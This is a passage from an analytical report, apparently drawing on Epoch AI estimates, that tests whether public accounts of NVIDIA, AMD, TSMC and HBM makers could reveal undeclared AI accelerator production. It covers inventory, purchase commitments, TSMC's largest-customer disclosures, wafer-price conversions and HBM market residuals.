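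Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the stranded chips amounted to almost two quarters of sales. The write-down reduced their value in the accounts to zero, but they would still work in a data center. NVIDIA reversed $180 million of the charge in the following quarter. If all of that came from selling chips it had already written off, about 60,000 left the warehouse without changing the reported value of inventory. A write-down should therefore prompt an inspector to physically count the chips, because the dollar value of inventory no longer shows how many the company holds.

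Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers if the US government approved the exports. At $3,480 each, they would make up $2.4 billion, or 28%, of the finished goods on NVIDIA's January balance sheet. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA completed 45% of them in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest over the other three quarters.

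Counting only accelerators sold would have missed both stocks, which total about 1.3 million accelerators if few of the H20s were sold. The inventory on the balance sheet is large enough to include the H200s, but it doesn't confirm the report, since $2.4 billion of newer accelerators would look the same.

The accounts don't show what became of the 700,000 H200s. Shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's data center revenue in the July 2026 quarter, or under $0.9 billion. The remaining $7.0 billion of finished goods could still have included all 700,000. NVIDIA could also have sold them elsewhere or written them down.

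### Why purchase commitments are not output

NVIDIA's purchase commitments have grown much faster than its purchases. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. NVIDIA said the July increase was mainly for memory, under multiyear supply contracts.

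| Financial year in which the July commitments fall due | Supply and capacity |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion |

Commitments are promises, so a rise of $160 billion in one quarter does not mean that suppliers made $160 billion of goods. Some of the money is for reserving factory capacity, and the parties may later change the quantities or dates. Two-thirds of the supply commitments in July were for fiscal 2028 or later. News reports sometimes quote a larger figure that also includes NVIDIA's commitments for cloud services, data center leases and investments in other companies. That figure was $366 billion in July, but the additional commitments are not for accelerator parts.

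It would still be useful if changes in commitments revealed how much a designer received. The balance follows a simple rule:

opening commitments + new orders − receipts = closing commitments

NVIDIA publishes its opening and closing commitment balances but not its new orders. The balance rose by $111 billion between July and October, so new orders exceeded receipts by that amount if none were cancelled. Receipts could have been $30 billion and new orders $141 billion, or $40 billion and $151 billion. Cancellations would add a third unknown.

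The purchases equation can give the missing figure for new orders if NVIDIA ordered nearly all the goods it received in a quarter before that quarter began. For the July quarter, purchases of $29.9 billion and a $160 billion rise in commitments imply new orders of about $190 billion. But this calculation takes the purchases as given, so it can't test them. An order placed and received within the same quarter would not appear in either balance. An inspector with access to the order book could get the missing information by asking for new orders, receipts and cancellations separately.

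### A forward check

The payment schedule does allow one test, because the purchases equation shows where the payments should appear in the accounts. In July, NVIDIA expected $92 billion of supply and capacity commitments to fall due between July 27, 2026 and January 31, 2027.

Some of it will become cost of revenue. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, which implies a cost of revenue of $29.2 billion. For the January quarter, it forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The midpoints imply a cost of revenue of $37.1 billion. Cost of revenue for the two quarters therefore totals about $66 billion, or between $64 billion and $68 billion across the forecast ranges.

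About $4 billion of the January figure comes from the lower margin, since the cost of the same revenue at October's margin would have been $32.8 billion. Some of the growth therefore reflects higher costs per accelerator rather than more chips.

That leaves a gap of about $26 billion. If NVIDIA received goods for every commitment due by January and bought nothing else, its inventory would have to rise from $31.6 billion to more than $57 billion. It grew by only $10.2 billion in the first half of the year. Some further growth would be normal as sales rise. In July, NVIDIA held about 17 weeks' worth of goods at that quarter's cost of revenue. Holding 17 weeks' worth at the January quarter's higher cost of revenue would take about $45 billion of inventory, which would account for $13.5 billion of the gap and leave about $12 billion.

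Prepayments could explain some of the remainder. A prepayment is what a designer pays a supplier before delivery, for example to secure scarce memory. The designer records it as a separate asset, outside inventory and cost of revenue, and moves it into inventory when the goods arrive. The purchases equation therefore includes the goods on delivery, which is the right time to count chips. The supplier records the same money as a liability until it delivers, so an inspector could compare the two entries.

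NVIDIA's prepaid expenses and other current assets were only $3.9 billion in April 2026, up from $3.2 billion in January, and that line includes items unrelated to chips. Companies usually record prepayments for goods due more than a year later as long-term assets. If prepayments account for much of the gap, one of these two lines should grow by billions of dollars by January 2027.

NVIDIA's October quarterly report allows a check about halfway through the 27 weeks. If the $92 billion fell due evenly, about $44 billion was due by October 25. Cost of revenue accounts for $29 billion of that, so inventory and prepayments together should have grown by about $15 billion since July. Much slower growth would suggest that suppliers were delivering late or that NVIDIA had scheduled most deliveries for the end of the year. Orders that NVIDIA placed after July and received before October would increase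 inventory further.

The check is too loose to reveal undeclared chips on its own, since $12 billion would pay for about 3.5 million accelerators at the H200's cost. It is useful for identifying questions that a supplier's delivery records could answer, such as whether NVIDIA had paid in advance, received the goods late or left them out of its inventory.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

The purchases equation works for AMD, but its result is harder to use because AMD's inventory figures combine Instinct accelerators with server processors and other products. AMD's inventory was $8.0 billion in March 2026, with $0.8 billion in raw materials, $4.7 billion in work in process and $2.5 billion in finished goods. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct brought in about 21% of AMD's revenue in 2025. It assigns Instinct a larger share of the inventory, 40%, because AMD attributed its inventory growth mainly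 to data center products. Epoch AI's range for the inventory share is 15% to 70%.

Accelerators could therefore account for $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion of AMD's inventory. That $4.4 billion range is about twice as wide as the range for NVIDIA's January inventory, although AMD is a much smaller company. NVIDIA's range may be too narrow, however, because a company's mix of sales may not match its mix of inventory on any given date, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

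AMD also wrote down $800 million of MI308X accelerators in the second quarter of 2025 because of export restrictions, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter after it obtained licenses and sold some of the chips. Neither the write-down nor the reversal changes the estimate of AMD's purchases, but Epoch AI had to avoid counting the same chips twice, once in the written-down batch and again in the fourth quarter's sales.

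Unfinished accelerators carry a similar risk, because adding inventory to later sales can count the same chips twice. Epoch AI leaves AMD's work in process out of its 2025 production estimate because most of those chips became sales in early 2026 and the lag calculation already includes them. The estimate does include finished accelerators that AMD had not sold by the end of March 2026.

The equation does not work for Google or Amazon. Outside partners, which for Amazon include Marvell and Alchip, handle manufacturing and packaging, so accelerators that the partners have not yet shipped do not appear in Google's or Amazon's inventory. After delivery, the two companies usually record the accelerators directly as property and equipment.

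An analyst could apply the equation to the partners instead, but their inventory includes goods for other customers. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue rather than its inventory, but this also requires several assumptions. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI removed 40% for networking chips and assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest, which left about $5.5 billion. It then estimated that Google received 441,000 accelerators in the first calendar quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000.

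Epoch AI does not model inventory for Google or Amazon, so it expects its estimates of their component use to be too low. The shortfall could be largest for HBM, because their partners may hold a lot of memory they have not yet packaged.

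## Matching the foundry's sales to the chip designers' purchases

NVIDIA's estimated $73.7 billion of purchases in fiscal 2026 came from many suppliers. Checking that estimate against one supplier's books requires knowing how much that supplier sold to NVIDIA, but companies rarely publish their sales to a named customer. TSMC comes closest to doing so. IFRS 8, the international accounting standard on business segments, requires a company to disclose its revenue from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total, but the company doesn't have to name the customer.

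### TSMC's largest customer

The figures are in note 39 of TSMC's consolidated financial statements for 2025.

| Customer | 2024 revenue | Share | 2025 revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | NT$352.3 billion | 12% | NT$727.0 billion | 19% |
| Customer B | NT$624.3 billion | 22% | NT$645.2 billion | 17% |
| All others | NT$1,917.7 billion | 66% | NT$2,436.9 billion | 64% |

News reports called the largest customer "client A" and gave its total as NT$726.9 billion, or $23.2 billion. At TSMC's average exchange rate for the year, the total would be $23.4 billion, less than 1% higher.

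Client A is almost certainly NVIDIA. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* bases the identification on a January 2026 podcast in which NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said NVIDIA had overtaken Apple as TSMC's top customer. A Taiwan News report reposted by user nl (2026) relies on the same statement, so it isn't independent confirmation. The size of Client A's payments to TSMC is better evidence. AMD, for example, could hardly have been Client A, because the payments equal two-thirds of its total 2025 revenue of $34.6 billion.

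TSMC assigns letters to its customers by size each year, so a customer's letter can change. Its 2024 annual report listed the customer with NT$352,271,213 thousand of revenue as Customer B. The next year's report lists the same amount under Customer A, so an analyst can use the amount to follow that buyer through the change. Following the rank instead leads to mistakes. TechSoda took the second-largest customer to be NVIDIA in both 2023, with 11% of revenue, and 2024, with 12%. But TSMC's table lists the 11% customer of 2023 separately, as Customer C, and gives no 2023 figure for the 12% customer, so that customer was below the disclosure threshold in 2023.

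TSMC's sales to client A equal about 31% of NVIDIA's estimated purchases and 37% of its cost of revenue. Sravan Kundojjala also calculated 37% of cost of revenue, up from 33% in 2024 (reposted by AI Gossip, 2026). Purchases are the better basis for comparison because they include a processor as soon as TSMC delivers it, which removes the manufacturing lag.

Two corrections would raise TSMC's share from 31% to about 34%. The first removes the charge for unwanted H20 orders, which reduces NVIDIA's purchases to $71.1 billion and brings the share to 33%. The second adjusts for NVIDIA's financial year ending 25 days after TSMC's. Client A's purchases doubled in a year, or grew about 20% a quarter, and at that rate a 25-day shift inflates NVIDIA's total by about 5%.

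Smaller differences remain in how the two companies record the same sales. TSMC subtracts expected returns and price allowances from revenue before it settles them with customers. At the end of 2025, its liability for these was NT$79.3 billion, or 2% of annual revenue. It also held NT$189.9 billion ($6.0 billion) that customers had paid to reserve capacity. TSMC later refunds these prepayments or deducts them from customers' bills, so an inspector comparing NVIDIA's bank transfers with TSMC's revenue would have to exclude the prepayments.

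None of this proves that the accounts agree, because neither company publishes TSMC's share of NVIDIA's purchases. When memory is the largest cost in an accelerator, that share could plausibly be a third or a quarter. Testing whether the accounts agree requires an independent estimate of what NVIDIA bought from TSMC, starting with the number of wafers.

### Converting TSMC's revenue into wafers

Dividing TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process, or node, by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers:

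wafers = node revenue ÷ price per wafer

TSMC does not publish its prices, so Epoch AI uses ranges.

| Process | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| 4-nanometer | $16,000 | $18,500 | $20,000 |
| 5-nanometer | $16,000 | $17,500 | $19,000 |

TSMC's revenue from the 5-nanometer process was about $38.0 billion in 2025. At the middle price, that comes to 2.17 million wafers. The low and high prices give 2.37 million and 2.00 million, so uncertainty about the price alone makes the wafer count uncertain by about 9% either way.

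Epoch AI compared its results for the 3-nanometer process with estimates from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The last column below gives the wafer price at which the two would agree.

| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Difference | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
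| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter, and 8% higher over the year. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 may be too low in some quarters, because TSMC sells several versions of the process and charges customers different prices. But in two of the four quarters, the price that would make the counts match is above Epoch AI's own range, so SemiAnalysis's count may also be somewhat low.

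This check does not cover the process NVIDIA used for its AI accelerators. heise's *Chip manufacturing* notes that NVIDIA was still making them on N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometer process that TSMC includes in its 5-nanometer category. Epoch AI reports no similar check for that category.

TSMC's total output provides a very rough check on Epoch AI's wafer prices. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, at an average price of about $7,000 (TSMC, 2026). If Epoch AI's prices are right, 3.4 million of these were 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, which brought in 60% of wafer revenue, and the other 11.6 million sold for an average of $3,600. If Epoch AI's prices for the advanced wafers were 10% lower, that average would rise only to $3,700. The check could therefore reveal a price that was wrong by a factor of two or three, but not one that was wrong by 10%.

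The conversion is also becoming less complete, because Epoch AI's ranges do not include a price for wafers made with TSMC's new 2-nanometer process. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that this process brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 3-nanometer share was 33%. If wafers still brought in 86% of TSMC's total revenue, as they did in 2025, 3-nanometer wafers earned about $13.3 billion, which is equivalent to 660,000 wafers at $20,000 each. This would be twice the count of a year earlier, but any price increase since 2025 would make the true number lower.

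### The client A gap

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's accelerators used 7.4% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometer wafers in 2025. It puts the world total at about 3.83 million, assuming TSMC makes 90% of them, so NVIDIA's accelerators used roughly 283,000. Epoch AI also estimates that the accelerators used 377,000 CoWoS wafers, the larger bases on which TSMC mounts processors and HBM before cutting them into packages.

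CoWoS prices depend on the version. Epoch AI assumes $12,000 a wafer for CoWoS-S, which most accelerators use, and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, which NVIDIA uses for Blackwell, its main accelerator generation in 2025. Epoch estimates that the four largest designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS. The three designers other than NVIDIA used about 184,000 wafers, which would cost $2.2 billion at the lower price, so NVIDIA's share was about $6.1 billion.

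| Item | Wafers | Average price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 283,000 | $17,500 | $5.0 billion |
| CoWoS | 377,000 | $16,200 | $6.1 billion |
| Estimated cost for accelerators | | | $11.1 billion |
| TSMC's sales to client A | | | $23.2 billion |
| Gap | | | $12.1 billion |

The accelerators account for less than half of TSMC's sales to client A. Several ordinary explanations could account for the rest, so the gap does not by itself show that NVIDIA made twice as many accelerators as Epoch AI counted.

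Higher prices could explain only a small part of the gap. To close it, TSMC would have had to charge more than twice what Epoch AI assumes. Pricing every processor wafer at $20,000, the top of the 4-nanometer range, would add $0.7 billion, and a CoWoS price 25% higher than assumed would add $1.5 billion. Contract prices are private, so outsiders can't confirm what TSMC charged, but an inspector could do so with a few invoices.

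NVIDIA may also buy testing and other services from TSMC, but these could explain only part of the gap. In 2025, TSMC earned NT$536.5 billion, or about $17.2 billion, from everything other than wafers. This was mainly from packaging, but also from services such as testing and making masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits on wafers. Subtracting the $8.3 billion that the four designers spent on CoWoS leaves $8.9 billion for all other services to TSMC's 534 customers. Even if NVIDIA had bought all of those services, about $3 billion of the gap would remain. If it had bought them in proportion to its 19% share of TSMC's revenue, they would explain only $1.7 billion.

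The limit also applies to CoWoS prices, since packaging falls under the same heading. So at least $3 billion of the gap must come from wafers, because NVIDIA either bought more than its accelerators needed or paid more per wafer.

The most likely reason for the gap is that NVIDIA also sells gaming chips, networking chips and server processors. Epoch AI's figures imply that products other than accelerators bring in 20% to 30% of NVIDIA's revenue, or $43 billion to $65 billion in fiscal 2026. These products would explain the whole gap if NVIDIA paid TSMC 19% to 28% of that revenue, compared with 6% to 7% of its accelerator revenue. A higher share is reasonable for gaming chips, which have no HBM and sell for much less than an accelerator with a processor of similar size.

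Outsiders can check some of these products better than others. Server processors are the easiest because NVIDIA's system designs fix how many each system contains. A Grace Blackwell rack, for example, has 36 Grace processors and 72 accelerators. For gaming chips, an analyst could estimate the number of wafers from estimated card sales and the area of each chip. As an invented example, if NVIDIA sold 30 million cards and got 100 working chips from each wafer, it would need 300,000 wafers, more than all its accelerators used. Networking chips are harder because they vary widely in size and manufacturing process, and some go to customers who buy no accelerators.

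Both the gap and TSMC's sales to this customer doubled from 2024 to 2025. In 2024, by the same method, NVIDIA's accelerators used about 135,000 processor wafers and 187,000 CoWoS wafers, worth $4.6 billion to $5.5 billion depending on the version of CoWoS. TSMC's sales to the same customer were about $10.9 billion, which leaves a gap of roughly $6 billion. If gaming chips were the only cause, NVIDIA would have had to double its spending on them in 2025. Networking chips and server processors fit this growth better, because NVIDIA sells many of them in the same systems as its accelerators. A consistent underestimate of TSMC's prices would also fit, as would undeclared accelerators if they were a steady share of production.

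Undeclared accelerators are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because TSMC had too little spare packaging capacity to make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. If NVIDIA had secretly used the rest, it could have made 22% more accelerators, at a cost of about $2.5 billion in processors and packaging, or a fifth of the gap.

However, this comparison would not detect a smaller omission. Leaving 5% of NVIDIA's accelerators out of a declaration would hide about $0.6 billion of purchases from TSMC, and a modest error in the estimate for gaming chips would be enough to mask that amount. TSMC's internal records would be far more useful than its accounts, because a list of client A's orders by product would separate gaming chips from accelerators without assumptions about price.

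### Chips bought through design partners

The client A comparison works because NVIDIA buys directly from TSMC and is large enough to pass the 10% threshold. Only two customers reached that threshold in 2025, when it was NT$381 billion (about $12 billion), so TSMC's accounts give no separate figure for AMD, Broadcom or Marvell. Some of the customers without separate figures are also large. TSMC's ten largest customers provided about 76% of its revenue in 2024, and the two in the table provided 34%, which leaves about 42% for the other eight.

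TSMC sells to Google's and Amazon's partners rather than to the two companies directly. For Google, an analyst would have to match TSMC's sales with Broadcom's purchases, then Broadcom's sales with Google's spending. The amounts in the second comparison would include Broadcom's profit, while those in the first would not.

Epoch AI estimates 81,000 CoWoS wafers for Google in 2025, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for companies other than Google, such as Meta. Both estimates could then be correct, but an inspector who compared Google's declaration with Broadcom's orders would find 15,000 more wafers in the orders. An agreement would have to specify which company declares each chip, or partners and their customers could each leave the declaration to the other.

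Purchases are also harder to interpret when a company has more than one partner. If Amazon moved an order from Marvell to Alchip, Marvell's purchases would fall and Alchip's would rise, even though the number of chips stayed the same. Anyone following only Marvell would think production had dropped.

TSMC does name one design partner, GUC, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others and has TSMC make them. TSMC owns 35% of GUC, so it has to list its sales to GUC as related-party transactions. In 2025 the parent company sold GUC NT$6.0 billion of goods and services, and its American sales subsidiary, TSMC North America, sold GUC another NT$25.1 billion. The two figures are listed separately, so an analyst who read only the parent's would miss about four-fifths of the total.

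TSMC's combined NT$31.1 billion in sales to GUC is more than GUC's total expenses for 2025. GUC (2026) reported sales of NT$34.1 billion for the year, and TSMC's accounts show GUC's net income as NT$3.8 billion, which leaves about NT$30.4 billion for all expenses, including salaries and tax. TSMC's sales to GUC also grew much faster than GUC's own sales, which rose 36%. TSMC's sales to all its associated companies were only NT$15.0 billion in 2024, so its sales to GUC at least doubled.

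The likely reason is that GUC received many chips that it had not sold by the end of the year. GUC could also have acted as an agent on some orders. Accounting rules require a company that only arranges a sale to record just its fee as revenue, not the price of the goods, so an agent's sales and cost of revenue can leave out the value of the chips. Unsold chips would raise the inventory on GUC's balance sheet, which should help distinguish the two explanations. A similar mismatch could arise for Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip, but TSMC publishes no figure for its sales to them that would reveal it.

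Outside packaging firms also complicate the comparison. A designer can buy finished wafers from TSMC and send them to a company such as ASE or Amkor for packaging. TSMC then records only the wafer sale. The packaging firm charges for its work but doesn't include the processors' value in its revenue or inventory if the designer still owns them. For NVIDIA, this would widen the client A gap by lowering the expected payments to TSMC. If other firms had done a tenth of NVIDIA's CoWoS work in 2025, those payments would be about $0.6 billion lower.

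### High-performance computing revenue

For designers below the 10% threshold, the closest regularly published figure is TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing. This made up 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and 68% (about $31.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. The category is much broader than AI, though news reports often treat it as a measure of AI demand. Besides AI accelerators, it includes processors for personal computers and servers, consumer graphics chips and networking chips. The devices TSMC lists range from tablets and game consoles to mobile-phone base stations.

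TSMC's high-performance computing revenue in 2025 was NT$2,192.9 billion, or about $70 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers spent $15.3 billion on processors and CoWoS packaging for accelerators, about 22% of that revenue. Client A's purchases were equivalent to a larger share, a third of the category, because the category also includes NVIDIA's gaming and networking chips.

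TSMC's high-performance computing category excludes phone chips, which made up 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and whose sales rise and fall with new phone models. The category's revenue is also an upper limit on accelerator sales, and TSMC reports it every quarter, while the client A figure covers a full year. Changes in this revenue are more informative than its level. It grew by NT$716 billion in 2025, and the increase in sales to client A equaled 52% of that. But a new game console or a recovery in computer sales could also increase it, and the category includes Apple's tablet and computer processors.

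Combining TSMC's high-performance computing category with its split by process would narrow the estimate, because many of the category's other products use older processes. In 2025 TSMC earned NT$1,179.9 billion from 5-nanometer wafers and NT$2,192.9 billion from high-performance computing, but its accounts do not show how much revenue belongs to both.

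## Matching memory makers' HBM sales to the chip designers' purchases

HBM has few uses outside accelerators, whereas TSMC makes so many chips for phones, games and ordinary computers that an analyst can't isolate the accelerator chips in its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced wafer capacity. An analyst who finds more HBM than known accelerators would use therefore has fewer other products to rule out than one who finds unexplained wafers at TSMC.

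Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so there are only three sellers' accounts to read. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on accelerator components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, partly because newer accelerators carry more of it. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes, while the later B300 has 288. At the illustrative price of $15 a gigabyte used earlier, the HBM in each undeclared B300 would cost more than $4,000.

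The main obstacle is that the memory makers do not consistently publish their HBM revenue.

### What the memory makers publish

HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and memory makers usually include its sales in their total for DRAM or for all memory. SK Hynix has sometimes disclosed HBM's share of its DRAM revenue, which was roughly 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron has given approximate dollar amounts for its HBM revenue, which passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025, grew by nearly 50% in the third, and reached nearly $2 billion in the fourth. Epoch AI bases its market estimates mainly on these two companies' disclosures and makes little use of Samsung's.

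SK Hynix's 2026 results give more detail on long-term contracts but don't make its HBM revenue any easier to find. SK Hynix (2026) reported total revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78.8 billion) for the third quarter, more than twice the value of the HBM market in 2025. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company expected HBM4, its newest generation, to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. The article's detailed account of the earnings call gives no revenue for either generation.

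Old percentages are a poor substitute for current ones. Sales of ordinary server memory also grew strongly in the third quarter, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026), so an analyst who assumed that HBM was still 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue would count part of that growth as HBM.

The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박. If that is right, Samsung's limited disclosure matters more now, because the largest seller's HBM revenue is the hardest to estimate.

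Major-customer figures could help, as they did with TSMC's client A. Korean accounting standards include the same 10% rule, but rising memory prices have raised the threshold in won. SK Hynix's revenue was 236.5 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter only matches its third, its revenue for the year will be about 341 trillion won, and a customer could spend 34 trillion won ($26 billion) without being disclosed separately. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the HBM that NVIDIA used from all suppliers in 2025. Even a disclosed figure would be hard to interpret, because it would combine HBM with any other memory the customer bought.

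### Estimating the market from one seller

When one seller's HBM revenue is known, Epoch AI estimates the size of the whole market by dividing that revenue by the seller's market share:

HBM market = one company's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

The market shares come from Counterpoint, a research firm. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was worth $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Micron's HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion in its closest fiscal quarter would be about 21% of that. If Micron's true share was 19%, the same revenue would imply a market of about $10.5 billion. The extra $1.0 billion would buy the memory for about 230,000 B300s at $15 a gigabyte.

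An error of one percentage point in a seller's market share changes the estimated market by about 5% if the share is 20%, but by less than 2% if it is 60%, which is a reason to start from a large seller. But SK Hynix's HBM revenue is also an estimate. If "40% of DRAM revenue" could mean anything from 38% to 42%, the estimated market could be 5% too high or too low even if the market share is exact.

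Micron's fiscal quarters end a month before calendar quarters, which adds a smaller error. The HBM market grew by about 20% a quarter during most of 2025, so the one-month difference would change the result by about 6%.

The formula is also circular. Calculating Micron's share requires an estimate of what Samsung and SK Hynix sold, so dividing Micron's revenue by that share gives a market total that includes the same estimate. If Samsung sold HBM to an undeclared buyer without Counterpoint knowing, the calculated total would omit those sales.

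Epoch AI checks its quarterly figures against annual estimates of the HBM market. The quarterly figures add up to about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, which match totals that Micron has given. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. These annual totals are probably more reliable than any single quarterly figure, but Micron can observe only its own sales and has to estimate its competitors'.

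### The 2025 comparison

An analyst can start from a market of $35 billion, estimate each designer's HBM use, and see how much remains. TrendForce, another research firm, published its own set of shares for 2025, and the table applies both sets to the same market.

| Designer | Epoch AI's share | Value | TrendForce's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 69% | $24.3 billion | 68% | $23.8 billion |
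| Google | 8% | $2.8 billion | 9% | $3.2 billion |
| AMD | 7% | $2.5 billion | 10% | $3.5 billion |
| Amazon | 6% | $2.1 billion | 8% | $2.8 billion |
| Residual | 10% | $3.5 billion | 5% | $1.8 billion |

The residual is the supply left over after subtracting the estimated demand of all known buyers. It can include HBM bought by other designers, stocks held by manufacturing partners, and errors in the estimates.

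The two firms nearly agree about NVIDIA, which makes a large error in its share less likely, although they may have relied on some of the same information. They agree much less about the smaller designers. TrendForce's figure is more than 40% higher than Epoch AI's for AMD and a third higher for Amazon. These differences halve the residual, even though the actual amount of memory is the same.

The residual limits how many accelerators NVIDIA could have hidden. If NVIDIA had used all $3.5 billion of the leftover HBM, it could have made about 14% more accelerators with the same average amount of memory. With TrendForce's shares, the limit would be about 7%. The equivalent limit from spare CoWoS capacity was 22%, so HBM appears to be a tighter constraint. But a small error in the market total changes the residual a lot. If Goldman Sachs's $36 billion is correct and the designers' use is unchanged,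 Epoch AI's residual grows from $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion.

The date correction can also remove the residual by mistake if an analyst applies it twice. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI left each accelerator in the quarter of its sale and moved the HBM supply back eight weeks instead. That supply, from about November 2024 to November 2025, was worth $31.6 billion. Epoch AI's newer estimates already date HBM demand to the quarter when designers used the memory, so they should be compared with the full $35 billion of supply. An analyst who compared the newer demand of $31.5 billion with the older supply of $31.6 billion would correct for the lag twice and conclude that almost no HBM was missing.

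Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. Epoch AI's residual was 15% in the first quarter of 2025 and only 3% in the fourth, but the fourth-quarter figure depended heavily on when NVIDIA had acquired the parts in its year-end inventory. A large residual can still be informative, as in late 2024, when more than a third of the quarter's HBM had no identified buyer among the four chip designers.

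### Who buys the HBM

An analyst also has to know whose accounts contain the HBM purchase. A chip designer could buy the memory and have it delivered to the packaging plant, or the foundry could buy it and include it in the price of the finished package. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA and AMD buy the memory themselves and hold it as raw materials, but neither company publishes a breakdown that would confirm this.

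TSMC's accounts make it very unlikely that TSMC bought most of NVIDIA's HBM and resold it. If it had, its revenue from client A would have included the memory as well as wafers and packaging. That revenue was $23.2 billion in 2025, less than the $24.3 billion estimated for NVIDIA's HBM alone. TSMC could have arranged purchases as an agent and recorded only a fee, but NVIDIA would still have been the buyer.

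NVIDIA also mentions buying memory when it explains its growing commitments, which suggests that it contracts for memory directly. HBM would then make up about a third of its corrected purchases of $71.1 billion in fiscal 2026. TSMC's sales to client A were about another third. The last third would have to cover everything else, including other memory, circuit boards, assembly and freight.

It is less clear who buys the HBM for Google's and Amazon's accelerators. If Broadcom buys it for Google's, the memory maker will record Broadcom as the customer, and Broadcom's revenue from Google will include the memory. If Google buys the HBM and supplies it to Broadcom, that revenue may exclude it. An analyst who guessed wrong could count the same memory twice or miss it altogether. SK Hynix has long-term contracts with large cloud companies, but these don't establish who buys the HBM, because cloud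 companies also need ordinary memory for their servers.

The HBM has to reach a packaging plant no matter who pays for it, so an inspector could compare the memory maker's shipments, the buyer's invoices and the plant's record of stacks received and attached. Some stacks will go to companies other than TSMC. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was expanding advanced packaging with Amkor and SPIL, so the inspector would need their records too.

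### Prices, packaging losses and stockpiles

A comparison between the dollars a memory maker received and the dollars a designer paid would not require an HBM price. If the price doubled, both amounts would double. But designers do not publish their HBM purchases, so Epoch AI estimates them from the number of accelerators:

HBM cost = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

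The supply side of the comparison then reflects the prices customers paid, while the demand side uses an assumed price. The table shows how much the 2025 comparison changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price per gigabyte | 10% higher | The four designers' HBM use rises by $3.2 billion |
| Packaging yield | 99% instead of 95% | Their HBM use falls by $1.3 billion |
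| HBM in NVIDIA's raw materials | 70% instead of 30% of the accelerator-related part | NVIDIA's stock of unpackaged HBM rises by $1.1 billion |

A price error of 10% would account for nearly all of the $3.5 billion residual. Such an error is easy to make because HBM prices are private and differ by generation. Even for HBM2E, an older generation, Epoch AI uses a range of $12 to $15 a gigabyte, and the top of that range is 25% above the bottom. The average price also changes when customers move to a new generation, as they did from HBM3E to HBM4 in 2026, even if each generation's price stays the same.

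Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and the increase can be estimated from SK Hynix's accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating profit was 632% higher. Operating costs, which are revenue minus operating profit, rose 63%, from about 13.1 trillion won to 21.3 trillion won. If each unit of memory cost the same to make and sell in both years, volume also rose by 63% and the average price by about 160%. These estimates are approximate, because better manufacturing lowers the cost per unit and staff bonuses raise costs without adding output. They also cover all of SK Hynix's products, not only HBM.

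HBM prices may not follow the same path, because suppliers and customers agree on them in advance. By October 2026, SK Hynix had settled its HBM prices and volumes for 2027. A new price could therefore take effect when the next year's contracts begin, and the jump in revenue would look like a jump in production.

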